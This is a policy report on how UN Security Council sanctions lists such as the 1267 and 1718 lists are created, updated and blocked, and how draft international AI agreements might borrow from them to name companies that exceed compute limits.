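# UN Security Council Sanctions Lists as a Model for an International AI Violator List

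## What is a UN sanctions list, and what would an AI list copy from it?

A UN sanctions list names people, companies, groups and ships against which every UN member state must take specified measures, such as freezing their money or refusing them entry. The UN Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security, creates the lists, and committees of its members update them. One list covers people and groups tied to Al-Qaida and Islamic State, and another covers the people and companies behind North Korea's weapons programmes.

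An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would need a similar way to tell all its parties at once which companies or other actors had broken the limits. No such list exists for AI. Here, "AI violator list" means a hypothetical list that governments would share under such an agreement.

### The Council, the veto and the committees

The Security Council has 15 members. Five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, which includes all UN member states, elects the other ten for two-year terms. A resolution on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member can let a measure it dislikes pass.

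UN sanctions bind states through four articles of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. Under Article 39, the Security Council determines that a situation threatens the peace. Article 41 then lets it order measures short of armed force, such as cutting economic relations and transport links. Those orders are binding because member states "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council" under Article 25 (*The United Nations Charter*, 2016, a set of extracts from New York University's Institute for International Law and Justice). Article 103 puts Charter duties above those under any other treaty, so a government cannot use a trade agreement to justify leaving a listed company's account open.

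According to Security Council Report, an independent organisation in New York that follows the Council's work, the Council must use its powers under Chapter VII of the Charter, which includes Articles 39 and 41, to set up a sanctions regime. Council decisions bind member states and the UN itself, but the organisation was less sure about the legal effect of resolutions that address individuals and armed groups directly, as some do. For most purposes this hardly matters, because sanctions reach a listed company through its bank, which must obey a government bound by Article 25. The UN Secretary-General reminded the Council that no other body can bind all member states at once, according to the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation's *UN Security Council holds power to enforce binding decisions*.

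The Council normally creates a sanctions committee to run each set of sanctions, or regime. All 15 Council members sit on every committee and decide by consensus, so any member, permanent or elected, can keep a name off the list. One of the ten elected members chairs the committee, which adds and removes names, rules on exemption requests and takes up reports of violations. By the UN's count, quoted by the sanctions database OpenSanctions, the Council has set up 30 regimes since 1966, starting with Southern Rhodesia. Fourteen were in force in spring 2025, before UN sanctions on Iran returned that September.

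The committees depend on the Council's members agreeing about small matters as well as large ones. On 4 August 2026, the members had still not agreed on who would chair the committees that year, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026). Denmark was due to lead that week's meeting of the Al-Qaida committee only because it held the Council's presidency that month.

### The 1267 list and the 1718 list

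Resolution 1267 created the 1267 Committee in 1999, after the United States indicted Osama bin Laden for the bombings of its embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam (UN News, *Security Council sanctions panel updates list of Al-Qaida operatives*). The committee's first target was the Taliban government of Afghanistan, which was sheltering bin Laden. In June 2011 the Council split the list in two and gave the Taliban names to a separate committee (Algeria's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Sanctions committees*). In 2015 it extended the remaining list to ISIL, also known as Islamic State or Da'esh.

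The 1267 list now covers people and groups anywhere in the world with ties to ISIL or Al-Qaida. In early June 2026 it held 336 names, made up of 248 individuals and 88 groups, companies or charities, according to Sanctions Intel's *UN ISIL (Da'esh) & Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee (Resolution 1267)*. Mr. Sanctions' *UNSC removes 3 from ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida sanctions* (2026) reports that the committee removed three names on 24 October, which would leave 333. The committee rarely adds names. France told the Council in February 2026 that the committee had agreed on one new name in three years, and in March it added two Iraqis accused of handling ISIL's finances.

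The 1718 Committee deals only with North Korea. The country carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council adopted resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and created the committee to oversee them. The committee's list names people and "entities" (the UN's word for companies, banks, agencies and other organisations) that take part in or support North Korea's nuclear, missile and other weapons programmes. Since 2013 the criteria have also covered those who help others evade the sanctions. The United Nations counts 80 individuals and 75 entities on the list, the newest dating from 30 March 2018. The committee still does some work; it amended one entry on 13 November 2026 (Mr. Sanctions, *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List*, 2026). But it no longer has the independent Panel of Experts that had investigated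 breaches for it since 2009, because a Russian veto ended the panel's mandate in April 2024 (Security Council Report, *August 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026).

### What a listing does, and who carries it out

People and groups on the 1267 list are subject to an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo. Under the freeze, every state must block their money and other property within its territory. The owners keep legal title but cannot use or sell what is frozen. Under the travel ban, states must refuse listed people entry or transit, though the ban by itself does not require anyone to arrest them. The arms embargo forbids supplying those listed with weapons, related equipment or military training. A listing is a political decision by the members of the committee and requires no court conviction. Its stated purpose is to prevent harm.

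UN sanctions on North Korea apply to the whole country as well as to listed people and companies. The arms embargo, for instance, already covers the entire state, so listing a North Korean trading company adds an asset freeze. Its officers also face a travel ban if the committee names them. The freeze covers anyone acting on the company's behalf and any firm it owns or controls. Governments must also close the foreign offices of listed companies and prohibit joint ventures with them.

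Sanctions on ships can leave their owners few lawful ways to earn money from them. The state that registers a merchant ship is its flag state, and that state's law governs the ship at sea. The 1718 Committee can require the flag state to strike a ship from its register or send it to a particular port, and it can require all states to close their ports to the ship and freeze it as an asset. Separately, states must bar their insurers from covering any vessel that they have reasonable grounds to believe carried banned goods.

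The UN has no customs service and no power over banks, so each government has to write the list into its own law, and they do so in different ways. Australia's Federal Register of Legislation (2008) carries an act that lets the Governor-General make regulations to apply the Chapter VII sanctions that Article 25 of the Charter obliges Australia to carry out. The European Union amends its own regulation each time the 1267 list changes. Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* (2026) gives notice of the 357th such amendment, which removed seven names on 2 June 2026, twelve days after the UN committee had taken them off its list, so the two lists did not match during that time.

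Governments pass the names on to whoever handles money or cargo. The UN Secretariat emails each change to states, regional organisations and private subscribers. After the 1267 Committee amended 21 entries in August 2026, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas passed the notice on to financial firms in *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026). Even VisionFund (2026), the microfinance arm of the charity World Vision, keeps a copy of a UN listing notice on its website. Compliance officers and port officials do most of the practical work of sanctions by comparing customers' names with the list.

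A national list such as the US Entity List works differently. The US government alone decides which foreign companies go on it, and exporters then need a US licence to send those companies goods or technology that American law controls. The list binds anyone subject to that law, but other governments have no duty to apply it and no formal way to block a listing.

### What an AI violator list would borrow

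To copy the UN's method, an AI treaty body would have to start with common criteria for listing. The Security Council writes down in advance what conduct can put a name on each list, and the wording limits who can be listed. For example, a militant group that kills civilians but has no tie to ISIL or Al-Qaida does not belong on the 1267 list. For AI, the conduct might be training a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power, or refusing an inspection. The parties would have to agree on the criteria before anyone violated them, because criteria written with one company in mind would look like an attack on that company's home state.

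The second feature worth copying is the single list. The United Nations merges the names from all its sanctions committees into one Consolidated List, which held 684 individuals and 193 entities in March 2025. The return of the Iran sanctions that September restored a list of 43 individuals and 78 entities (Iran Watch, 2025). Each entry has a permanent reference number whose first letters identify the regime, such as QD for Al-Qaida and KP for North Korea. The criteria and measures still differ from one regime to another.

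The entries have to be detailed enough for a stranger to act on. The entry for Abdul Rehman Makki of the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, which appears in the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026), gave six other spellings of his name, two passport numbers and a street-level address. Entries also need regular updating. On 20 November 2026 the 1267 Committee amended 81 entries, about a quarter of its list, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 81 Entries* (2026). An AI list would probably hold far fewer names, but companies can set up subsidiaries more easily than people can acquire passports, so the list would need company registration numbers and an ownership rule like the one in the North Korea freeze.

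Every party must also be obliged to act on a list of this kind. Otherwise, it may embarrass a company but leave its suppliers free to carry on. Asset freezes would carry over to AI firms without much change. The closest equivalent to an arms embargo would be a ban on selling the listed company advanced chips or renting it computing power, and the closest equivalent to closing ports would be a ban on hosting its systems in data centres. The legal footing would be weaker, though, because Article 25 of the UN Charter binds all UN members to the Council's decisions, including members that opposed them, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it. A listed company could move its work to a state outside the treaty, and that state would not be breaking any obligation by taking it in.

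People and groups can also get off the UN lists. Those on the 1267 list can apply to an independent Ombudsperson, and a separate UN office, the Focal Point for De-listing, receives requests from those on most other lists. Delisting might matter more for AI than for terrorism. The 1267 Committee's own entries described six of the seven men it removed in May 2026 as dead or reportedly dead, and the seventh, Makki, had died in December 2024, so their removal changed nobody's behaviour. A listed company is still in business and wants its customers back, so it has a reason to comply if compliance reliably ends the listing. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) describes an October 2026 draft rule on trade secrets that uses this incentive. It would let China's commerce ministry lift measures against a foreign company that stops the infringement or pays compensation.

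Finally, someone other than the accusing government has to establish the facts. Ten experts in New York do this for the 1267 Committee, under a mandate that runs to June 2027, according to Security Council Report. AI violations would be harder to observe from outside. Outsiders can photograph a tanker passing oil to another ship at sea, but they can see little of what would prove a breach when a training run takes place inside a private data centre. Investigators would need a right of access, which the state hosting the data centre would have to grant.

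The main difficulty with the comparison is that the leading AI developers are American and Chinese companies, and the United States and China are both permanent members of the Council. The Council adopted resolutions 1267 and 1718 unanimously, when no permanent member wanted to shield the Taliban or North Korea's weapons programme. It is hard to imagine a unanimous vote against a company that either government considers a national asset.

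The two governments already penalise each other's companies over AI, each under its own law. On 19 October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets in Google's AI technology. China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations and published its draft rule a week later. The rule would let it restrict the trade, investment and staff of foreign firms it accuses of the same offence. Neither government had to present its evidence to a body that the other accepts.

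If AI cases went to the Security Council, its decisions on them would be binding under Article 25, but any permanent member could veto them. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI or on settlement through regional bodies. Sanctions fall under Chapter VII, so a permanent member may vote on, and veto, a measure against its own company.

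## What do draft AI agreements say about naming violators?

Researchers and campaign groups published several detailed plans for an international AI agreement between 2023 and 2025. At least five cover what should happen after a violation, but none of those five creates a shared list of violators. Under most of the plans, each government promises to keep the companies on its territory within the limits, and the other parties hold it to that promise.

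The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The agreement would put the United States and China jointly in charge. A companion draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of the wording but has a different voting rule. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an earlier, much shorter draft that would limit the computing power used to train a model. Two other plans lack a full treaty text. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would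 rely on national testing institutes, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would control the supply and use of chips.

| Plan | Who looks for violations | Who decides | Who can block | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The parties' intelligence services and a joint technical body | A council of the United States and China, by consensus | Either country | Extra monitoring, loss of AI hardware, a call for sanctions |
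| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | An international agency, with help from the parties | A 15-member council, by majority | No single member | The same measures |
| Miotti | Each state, which reports suspects to the UN Security Council | The Security Council, on any UN measures | Any permanent member | Investigation by states; negotiation of disputes |
| Scholefield and colleagues | National AI safety institutes | The institutes judge the risk and governments enforce | The developer's home government, by failing to act | A pause in the model's development |
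| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Auditors, customs agencies and cloud companies | Mostly national regulators | Each regulator, within its own country | Lost licences, fines, trade restrictions |

### Two governments with a veto each

The MIRI draft bans new training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations a computer performs) and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. Leading companies passed the 10^24 limit years ago. By 2025, about 30 models had used more than ten times that amount, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

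A number like this would be a usable criterion for listing because it would apply to every company alike. Investigators also would not have to prove intent, since unauthorised development beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. But if waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, and the change would not need approval for thirty days. A training run that was legal when it began could therefore become a violation partway through.

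An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, so either country could block a decision. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body, which would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The Council could invite other parties to its discussions, but they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can adapt the agreement faster, and that the consensus rule protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

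Article XI sets out what happens when one party suspects another of a violation. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The visit requires the Council's approval by consensus. The host government then has 24 hours to grant access, and it has a say in choosing the inspectors. If the Council finds a violation, it may impose extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the stronger measures in Article XII.

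Under the consensus rule, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing any training run above the monitoring threshold before it starts, so either country can stop the other's companies from training a large model. If a company went ahead anyway, its government could use the same rule to keep the Council from finding a violation, because neither Article III, on voting, nor Article XI requires a member to recuse itself from its own case.

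The accused under Article XI is always a state. If a company trained too large a model, the Council would consider the training only as evidence that the company's government had failed to stop it. Under Article IX, each government is responsible for punishing companies and researchers for banned research.

### Sanctions that each government chooses

Companies can themselves become targets under Article XII. It applies when there is credible evidence that "a State or other actor", inside or outside the agreement, is building or is about to build superintelligence in breach of the limits. Any party may then take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks to seizing chips and bombing data centres. These are a last resort, so except in emergencies governments should first try measures such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans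 and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

Two of those measures, asset restrictions and visa bans, closely resemble the asset freeze and travel ban that follow a UN listing, but each government would pick its own targets on its own evidence. The Council can call for sanctions under Article XI, but the article does not oblige any party to impose them. One government might freeze a company's money while another went on selling it chips. The result would look much like the separate national sanctions that the United States and China already use against each other's firms, except that a treaty would justify them.

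The public statement that must accompany each Protective Action is the closest equivalent to a list entry. In it, the acting government must identify the activities and assets it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop. It must also stop if the parties' joint organisation certifies that the dangerous work has ended. These requirements resemble a reason for listing and a route to delisting. However, the statement is required only for forceful measures, not for the sanctions that come before them, and the attacking government writes it.

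The draft does provide for lists of what is permitted. The technical body keeps a whitelist of training techniques that companies may use in monitored runs, and it helps the parties keep lists of approved inspectors.

Article I of the draft also denies countries outside the agreement any AI chips or chip factories that could help build superintelligence without supervision. The sister draft on the book's website sets a presumption against selling AI chips to a non-party or a company based there, and in favour of sales among the parties. This makes it harder for a company to escape the limits by moving to a non-party, because its new host would struggle to buy chips. But because the rule is based on the buyer's country, a company that broke the limits inside a member state would keep the presumption in its favour unless the council imposed a restriction on that state. A list of named violators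 could fill this gap.

### The same rules without a veto

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft has almost the same Articles XI and XII but a different voting rule. Its 15-member Executive Council has the same make-up as the Security Council, including the permanent members, but each member has one vote and none has a veto. A simple majority can approve an inspection or find a violation. With all 15 members voting, eight could find the United States or China in violation and call for sanctions.

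A permanent member could not easily restore its veto later, because changing the voting procedure requires an amendment, and a single state can defeat an amendment by objecting.

Under this draft, the agency also keeps information about declared training runs to itself until it determines that a run breaks the treaty. It must then give all the parties enough information to judge the case for themselves, and the draft does not require a council vote first. Like a UN list, such a notice would let every government learn of the same violation from the same source, but it would cover only declared runs and would not oblige governments to act. In the MIRI version, the technical body must share what it knows about declared runs with the United States and China.

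Majority voting could deter powerful states from joining. Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members, and other states with large economies and armed forces, to join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests.

### Leaving it to national authorities

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty with no central council to vote on violations. Developers could train models above a set amount of computing power as long as auditors were satisfied. The auditors would include AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to make sure that its development paused, whether or not the developer had broken a rule.

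The institutes might be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, because such tests need security clearance and deep access to the system. Scholefield and colleagues expect that the institutes would have to accept each other's results. An American institute would then judge American models, and the American government would enforce the verdict. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

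The same paper reviews a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation that would certify states that met its standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A UN list restricts only the few parties it names, whereas this proposal would restrict every state until it was certified. The organisation would assess governments, governments would license companies to train large models, and cloud companies could refuse to serve any firm without a licence.

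Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to proposing a list of firms. Chipmakers that exceeded their production quotas could lose their licences, pay fines or go on a blacklist that cut them off from the machines and design software they need. In one of the proposed mechanisms, a chip performs a set amount of computation and then stops, or slows drastically, until its owner obtains a new licence. The licensing authority could refuse if the chip had moved to a prohibited country or had links to a "disallowed actor". A refusal would take effect inside the chip, without waiting for a bank or a customs officer, but it would be only as reliable as the hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version using the chip's built-in software could be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low.

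They would also have cloud companies verify the identity of customers who want large amounts of computing power, and check their names against existing sanctions lists, including the UN's Consolidated List. As the UN list stands, that check might catch a front company for North Korea's weapons programme, but not a company that exceeded a training limit, since no UN sanctions regime has that as a criterion. But a cloud company that already screened its customers could add an AI list at little extra cost. The penalties for careless screening can be heavy. The paper's example is TD Bank, which the US Treasury fined $1.3 billion in 2024 for failures in checking its customers.

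The authors leave open who would keep the blacklist. To track chips, they suggest an international body that might have no formal authority over states. It could raise "reputational or technical flags" about a company, and national regulators and suppliers would decide how to respond. Nobody would need to veto a flag, because a government that disagreed could ignore it.

### Reputation, and the role left to the UN

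A flag may still do some good if governments and companies care about their standing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes what he calls the pessimistic case, in which the NATO countries and China have signed a limit on training and none of them can remotely switch off another's chips. He argues that little material pressure would then bind the great powers, and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. An official finding would be more valuable in that case, because a government's reputation suffers only if others believe the accusation.

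Some of the treaties Finke surveys give reason to doubt that naming violators works. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States and Russia accuse each other of violations. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their national plans by September 2025, although the deadline was in February, and it is hard to shame one government for missing a deadline that most others also missed.

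A state that expected a damaging finding could also withdraw from the agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice and Miotti six. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, during which the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

Some of these plans give the United Nations a role, mostly as a place to send evidence. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the panel as a way to build scientific consensus, and cite advice that it should report on both the benefits and the risks of AI so that more states take part. Such reports could help governments decide where to set a limit, which is a different task from deciding who has broken one.

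Miotti gives the Security Council the more direct role. Article II of his treaty requires states to investigate credible threats and to report to the Council any individual or group they suspect of developing or using highly dangerous AI. It is the only one of the five plans that routinely requires governments to name suspects. The duty also covers suspects in other countries, so China and the United States could report each other's laboratories. The treaty contains no sanctions and leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations, so any penalty would need the Council's approval, and either country could veto a penalty against its own laboratories.

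## How does a name get onto a UN list, and who can stop it?

Any UN member state can propose a name for a sanctions list, including states that have no seat on the Security Council. The proposal goes to the committee that runs the list, which adds the name unless one of its 15 members objects within a week or two.

### What a proposal has to contain

The proposing government first has to show that its target meets the criteria for the list. For the 1267 list, the person or group must be "associated with" ISIL or Al-Qaida, which includes helping to finance, plan or carry out their activities, arming them, or recruiting for them. Support paid for with the proceeds of crime, such as drug trafficking, also counts, according to a summary of the criteria by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board.

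The North Korean criteria are broader. Since 2013 the 1718 Committee has been able to list anyone who has contributed to an activity that the Council's resolutions prohibit. Later resolutions banned North Korea's exports of coal, seafood and textiles, among other goods, so a shipping agent can be listed for moving coal without ever having handled a missile part. The committee can also extend the travel ban to relatives of people who work on the weapons programmes.

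Ships have their own list, separate from the one for people and entities. To list a ship, the committee needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that it was involved in prohibited programmes or activities. If the flag state refuses to allow an inspection on the high seas and also refuses to send the ship to a port for one, the committee must consider listing the ship, according to the UN Security Council's summary of the measures. An AI treaty could apply the same idea to data centres, so that an operator's refusal to admit inspectors would be grounds for considering a listing, even without proof of what was running inside.

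The government then writes a statement of case. The 1267 Committee's rules, the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), require the statement to contain specific information that the target meets the criteria and to identify the kind of evidence behind it, such as intelligence, court records or the target's own admissions. The committee can release the statement on request, except for the parts that the proposing state marks as confidential. That state can also ask the committee to keep its identity secret. A listed person may therefore know the outline of the case against him but not which government brought it. A large AI company would probably demand more disclosure before accepting a listing, and its home government would probably support the demand.

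The proposal must also identify the target well enough for a bank or border guard to recognise it. For a company, that means its registered and former names, parent company, subsidiaries, managers and registration number. The 1718 Committee also asks for bank account numbers, according to the UN Security Council's *Sanctions List Materials*. The 1267 Committee encourages governments that propose a group or company to also propose its decision-makers. If an AI treaty body did the same, a laboratory's executives could face a travel ban along with the freeze on its accounts.

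Before proposing a name for the 1267 list, a government is supposed to ask the target's home country for information, if it can. The home country can block the listing only if it has a seat on the Council, and only the permanent members always have one. A state outside the Council may attend a committee meeting on a matter that affects its interests, if the committee agrees to invite it, but it takes no part in the decision.

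### Silence counts as consent

The committee's chair sends the proposal to all the members and sets a deadline. The 1718 Committee allows five working days, or fewer in urgent cases, though usually at least two. The 1267 Committee allows ten full working days, which the chair may shorten in an emergency. If no member objects by the deadline, the committee approves the listing without a vote. UN diplomats call this the no-objection procedure.

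A proposed listing passes unless a member of the UN committee acts to stop it before the deadline. The UN Secretariat tells the other members who has done so, normally on the same day, but the public may never find out because the committees meet behind closed doors. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, by contrast, either the United States or China could prevent a challenge inspection by leaving the request unanswered.

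Once the 1267 Committee approves a name, the Secretariat updates the list the same day if possible, and otherwise by the end of the next working day. It publishes a summary of the reasons for the listing and sends all governments a formal diplomatic note. Within three working days, it must also write to the country where the person or company is thought to be and ask the police organisation INTERPOL to circulate a special notice. When the 1718 Committee amended one of its entries on Friday 13 November 2026, the Secretariat emailed notice of the change the following Monday afternoon, as the copy posted by Mr. Sanctions shows.

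The target usually learns of the listing from its own government, and only after it has taken effect. This secrecy is meant to stop a terrorist from emptying a bank account before it is frozen. Secrecy is less necessary for an AI company, whose data centres are hard to move, so an AI treaty body could hear the company first and freeze its money only if it found the allegations justified.

### Names written into a Council resolution

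The Security Council can also list people directly by naming them in an annex to a resolution. The resolution applies the asset freeze or travel ban to everyone named and to those who act for them. The Council has used this route for North Korea far more than most descriptions of the committee suggest. The figures below come from the UN Security Council's account of how the 1718 list grew and from the UN (2018) announcement of the last additions.

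| When and how the names went on | People | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| Committee decisions, 2009 and 2012 | 5 | 11 |
| Council resolutions, 2013 | 7 | 8 |
| Committee decision, July 2014 | 0 | 1 |
| Council resolutions, 2016 | 27 | 22 |
| Council resolutions, 2017 | 40 | 12 |
| Committee decision, 30 March 2018 | 1 | 21 |
| Total | 80 | 75 |

The Council itself chose 74 of the 80 people, and the committee chose six. The committee chose 33 of the 75 companies, but it approved 21 of those on a single day.

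Most of the annexes came with resolutions that the Council passed after a nuclear test or a missile launch. At those times China and Russia were willing to accept new sanctions, and the United States could attach names to the text. In 2017 alone, the Council passed four resolutions that added names. This route depends on crises, and names left out of one resolution have to wait for the next or go through the committee.

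In the Council, by contrast, an elected member that objects to a name in the annex can only vote against the whole text, and may lose. A permanent member has a strong position in the negotiations before the vote, because the sponsors know it can veto the text.

Fast negotiation can also produce mistakes, or at least disputes about mistakes. Resolution 2270 of March 2016 included a list of ships said to belong to Ocean Maritime Management (OMM), a North Korean shipping company that the committee had listed in 2014. China voted for the resolution and then announced that four of the ships were not OMM's. "If you make a mistake, then you correct the mistake," its ambassador told Reuters, in a report carried by Fortune (2016). American and other Western officials said they had checked the names carefully. The committee removed the four ships from the list within three weeks, after China obtained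 written promises that the ships would stop using North Korean crews. One of them, the Jin Teng, had already been detained in the Philippines.

### How a hold works

A committee member that is not ready to reject a proposal can place a hold on it, which pauses the deadline while the member considers. Any of the 15 members can do this, so an elected member such as Latvia has the same power to delay as China. The 1267 Committee requires the member to give a reason. While the matter is pending, other members may add their own holds. After three months, the holding member must report on its progress.

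A member's hold on a proposal at the 1267 Committee can last up to six months from the end of the original ten-day period. The member can then ask for up to three more months in "extraordinary circumstances". When the time is up, the committee treats the proposal as approved unless a member objects. Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018) describes the same periods for the North Korea list, normally six months and then up to three more. The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023) set a similar rule for the Haiti sanctions committee, which also approves the proposal by default at the end.

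The 1718 Committee approves a proposal by default when the extended hold runs out, though press reports often describe the opposite. In 2022, TRT World reported that the proposal is then permanently dropped. The two accounts can be reconciled because a government that has delayed a listing for nine months can still block it by objecting on the last day. The default defeats only a government that doesn't want even the other members to see it refuse, so it gives some protection against idle obstruction but none against a determined opponent.

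Any Council member can temporarily block a name by placing a hold on it. The hold lapses when that member leaves the Council, so the sponsors of a listing can wait out an elected member. They can also take the matter to the full Council, as the 1267 guidelines allow when consensus fails. The elected member has only one of the 15 votes there. Neither method works against the five permanent members, which never leave the Council and can veto the resolution, so they can block a name indefinitely.

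### What China's hold changed in 2018

On 23 February 2018 the United States asked the 1718 Committee to list 33 ships, 27 shipping companies and one Taiwanese man for helping North Korea smuggle oil and coal. The same day, the United States imposed its largest package of national sanctions on North Korea up to that time. The proposal would bar all 33 ships from ports worldwide and deregister the 14 that were not North Korean, according to TRT World's *China delays US bid to blacklist ships, companies over North Korea*.

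China placed a hold on Friday 2 March, the last of the five working days. The committee's Dutch chair told the members in a letter described in the South China Morning Post's *China holds up US bid for UN ban of ships*. China gave no public reason until the following Tuesday, when a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the hold and said China needed more time to investigate, as Free Malaysia Today's *China requests ‘time’ for probe into N. Korea-tied ships* (2018) reported.

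Four weeks later the United States proposed a shorter list. It filed the proposal on Thursday 29 March, and the committee approved it the next day, faster than even the two-day minimum that usually applies in urgent cases. Members had evidently agreed on the list before they received the proposal. The final list had 27 ships, 21 companies and the same man, Tsang Yung Yuan. The total had dropped from 61 names to 49, but it was still the largest set of listings the committee had ever approved, according to Marine Link.

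Because of the hold, the United States lost about a fifth of its names and five weeks in all. China still allowed some companies with Chinese addresses to be listed. By NK News's count, 12 of the 21 companies were North Korean, three were in Hong Kong and two were in mainland China. The others were registered in Panama, Samoa, the Marshall Islands and Singapore.

The reasons given for each entry show how much detail the sponsors had. Huaxin Shipping of Hong Kong had instructed a ship to collect 8,000 tonnes of coal from the North Korean port of Nampo, and the ship's master had orders to cover the ship's name with canvas while in port. Another Hong Kong company, Chang An Shipping, was listed at the same address, down to the room. One ship on the list had no international registration number. Such specific evidence makes it harder for a friendly government to claim that it needs more information.

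But these were minor shipping firms, and China lost little by giving them up. The case is encouraging for an AI list only if the accused are similar companies, such as brokers who smuggle chips. It is weaker evidence about how a proposal to list a leading laboratory would fare.

A few months earlier, in December 2017, China had also asked for more time on an American proposal to list ships, according to NK News' *China asks for delay on UN vote to blacklist ships*. The committee listed four ships on 28 December (UN, 2017) and three more on 16 October 2018. It has added no individuals or entities to the 1718 list since 30 March 2018, more than eight years ago.

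### When the target is closer to home

The next American request to the 1718 Committee came on 3 August 2018, when the United States asked for the listing of Agrosoyuz Commercial Bank in Moscow. It accused the bank of opening accounts for front companies of a North Korean bank already under UN sanctions. The request also covered a North Korean banker in Moscow and two companies, one Chinese and one North Korean. Members had until 10 August to object, according to TRT World's *US blacklists Russian bank over North Korea sanctions*. None of the four was listed, and the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018) records no more entries at the end of the year than in March. The United States had imposed its own sanctions on the bank the day it made the request, so it needed the committee's consent only to make other countries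 act too.

In January 2022, after a run of North Korean missile tests, the United States put national sanctions on five North Koreans linked to the missile programme and asked the committee to list them too. Four of them worked in China as representatives of organisations under North Korea's weapons research academy. China and then Russia again blocked the request. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, complained that opposing the sanctions gave North Korea "a blank check". According to Security Council Report, China and Russia have argued that the Council should ease the sanctions because of their effect on ordinary North Koreans, and they blame the United States and its allies for the tension. On that view, further listings would make things worse whatever the evidence against the five.

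The longest fight over listing one person on the 1267 list concerned Masood Azhar, the founder of Jaish-e-Mohammed, a Pakistani militant group that has been on the list since 2001. India proposed him in 2016, and the United States, Britain and France tried later, but China blocked each attempt, saying that the members needed more study and agreement. In February 2019 a suicide bomber from the group killed 40 Indian police in Kashmir. The three governments proposed Azhar again, and China again placed a hold.

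This time the United States circulated a draft Council resolution that would have listed him directly. To block it, China would have had to cast a public veto on behalf of a man whose organisation was already on the list. China objected to the tactic, but on 1 May 2019 it lifted its hold and the committee added him. The threat of an open vote seems to have helped, though the attack and pressure from India may have mattered as much. China had also been protecting an ally's interests rather than its own, which made it easier to concede.

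Western governments block names too. In 2025 Pakistan and China asked the 1267 Committee to list the Balochistan Liberation Army, a separatist group that attacks Pakistani forces and Chinese projects in Pakistan, along with its suicide squad, the Majeed Brigade. They argued that the group operated from Afghanistan alongside Al-Qaida and others. The United States, Britain and France blocked the request because they saw too little evidence of a link to Al-Qaida or ISIL, and they blocked it again in June 2026. The United States had itself designated the group a foreign terrorist organisation in August 2025, but objected that it did not fit this list.

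That objection is legitimate, since the criteria exist to keep governments from adding all their enemies to the 1267 list. It is also politically convenient, and outsiders have trouble telling which motive is at work. China's request for more time in 2018 was ambiguous in the same way. Neither committee has an independent body that rules on whether a proposal meets the criteria before the members decide. Experts may supply evidence, but the governments judge it, and a government can present a political choice as doubt about the evidence. An AI list with a numerical criterion, such as a computing limit, would leave less room for this, though a member could still dispute the measurement.

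### Fourteen ships still waiting

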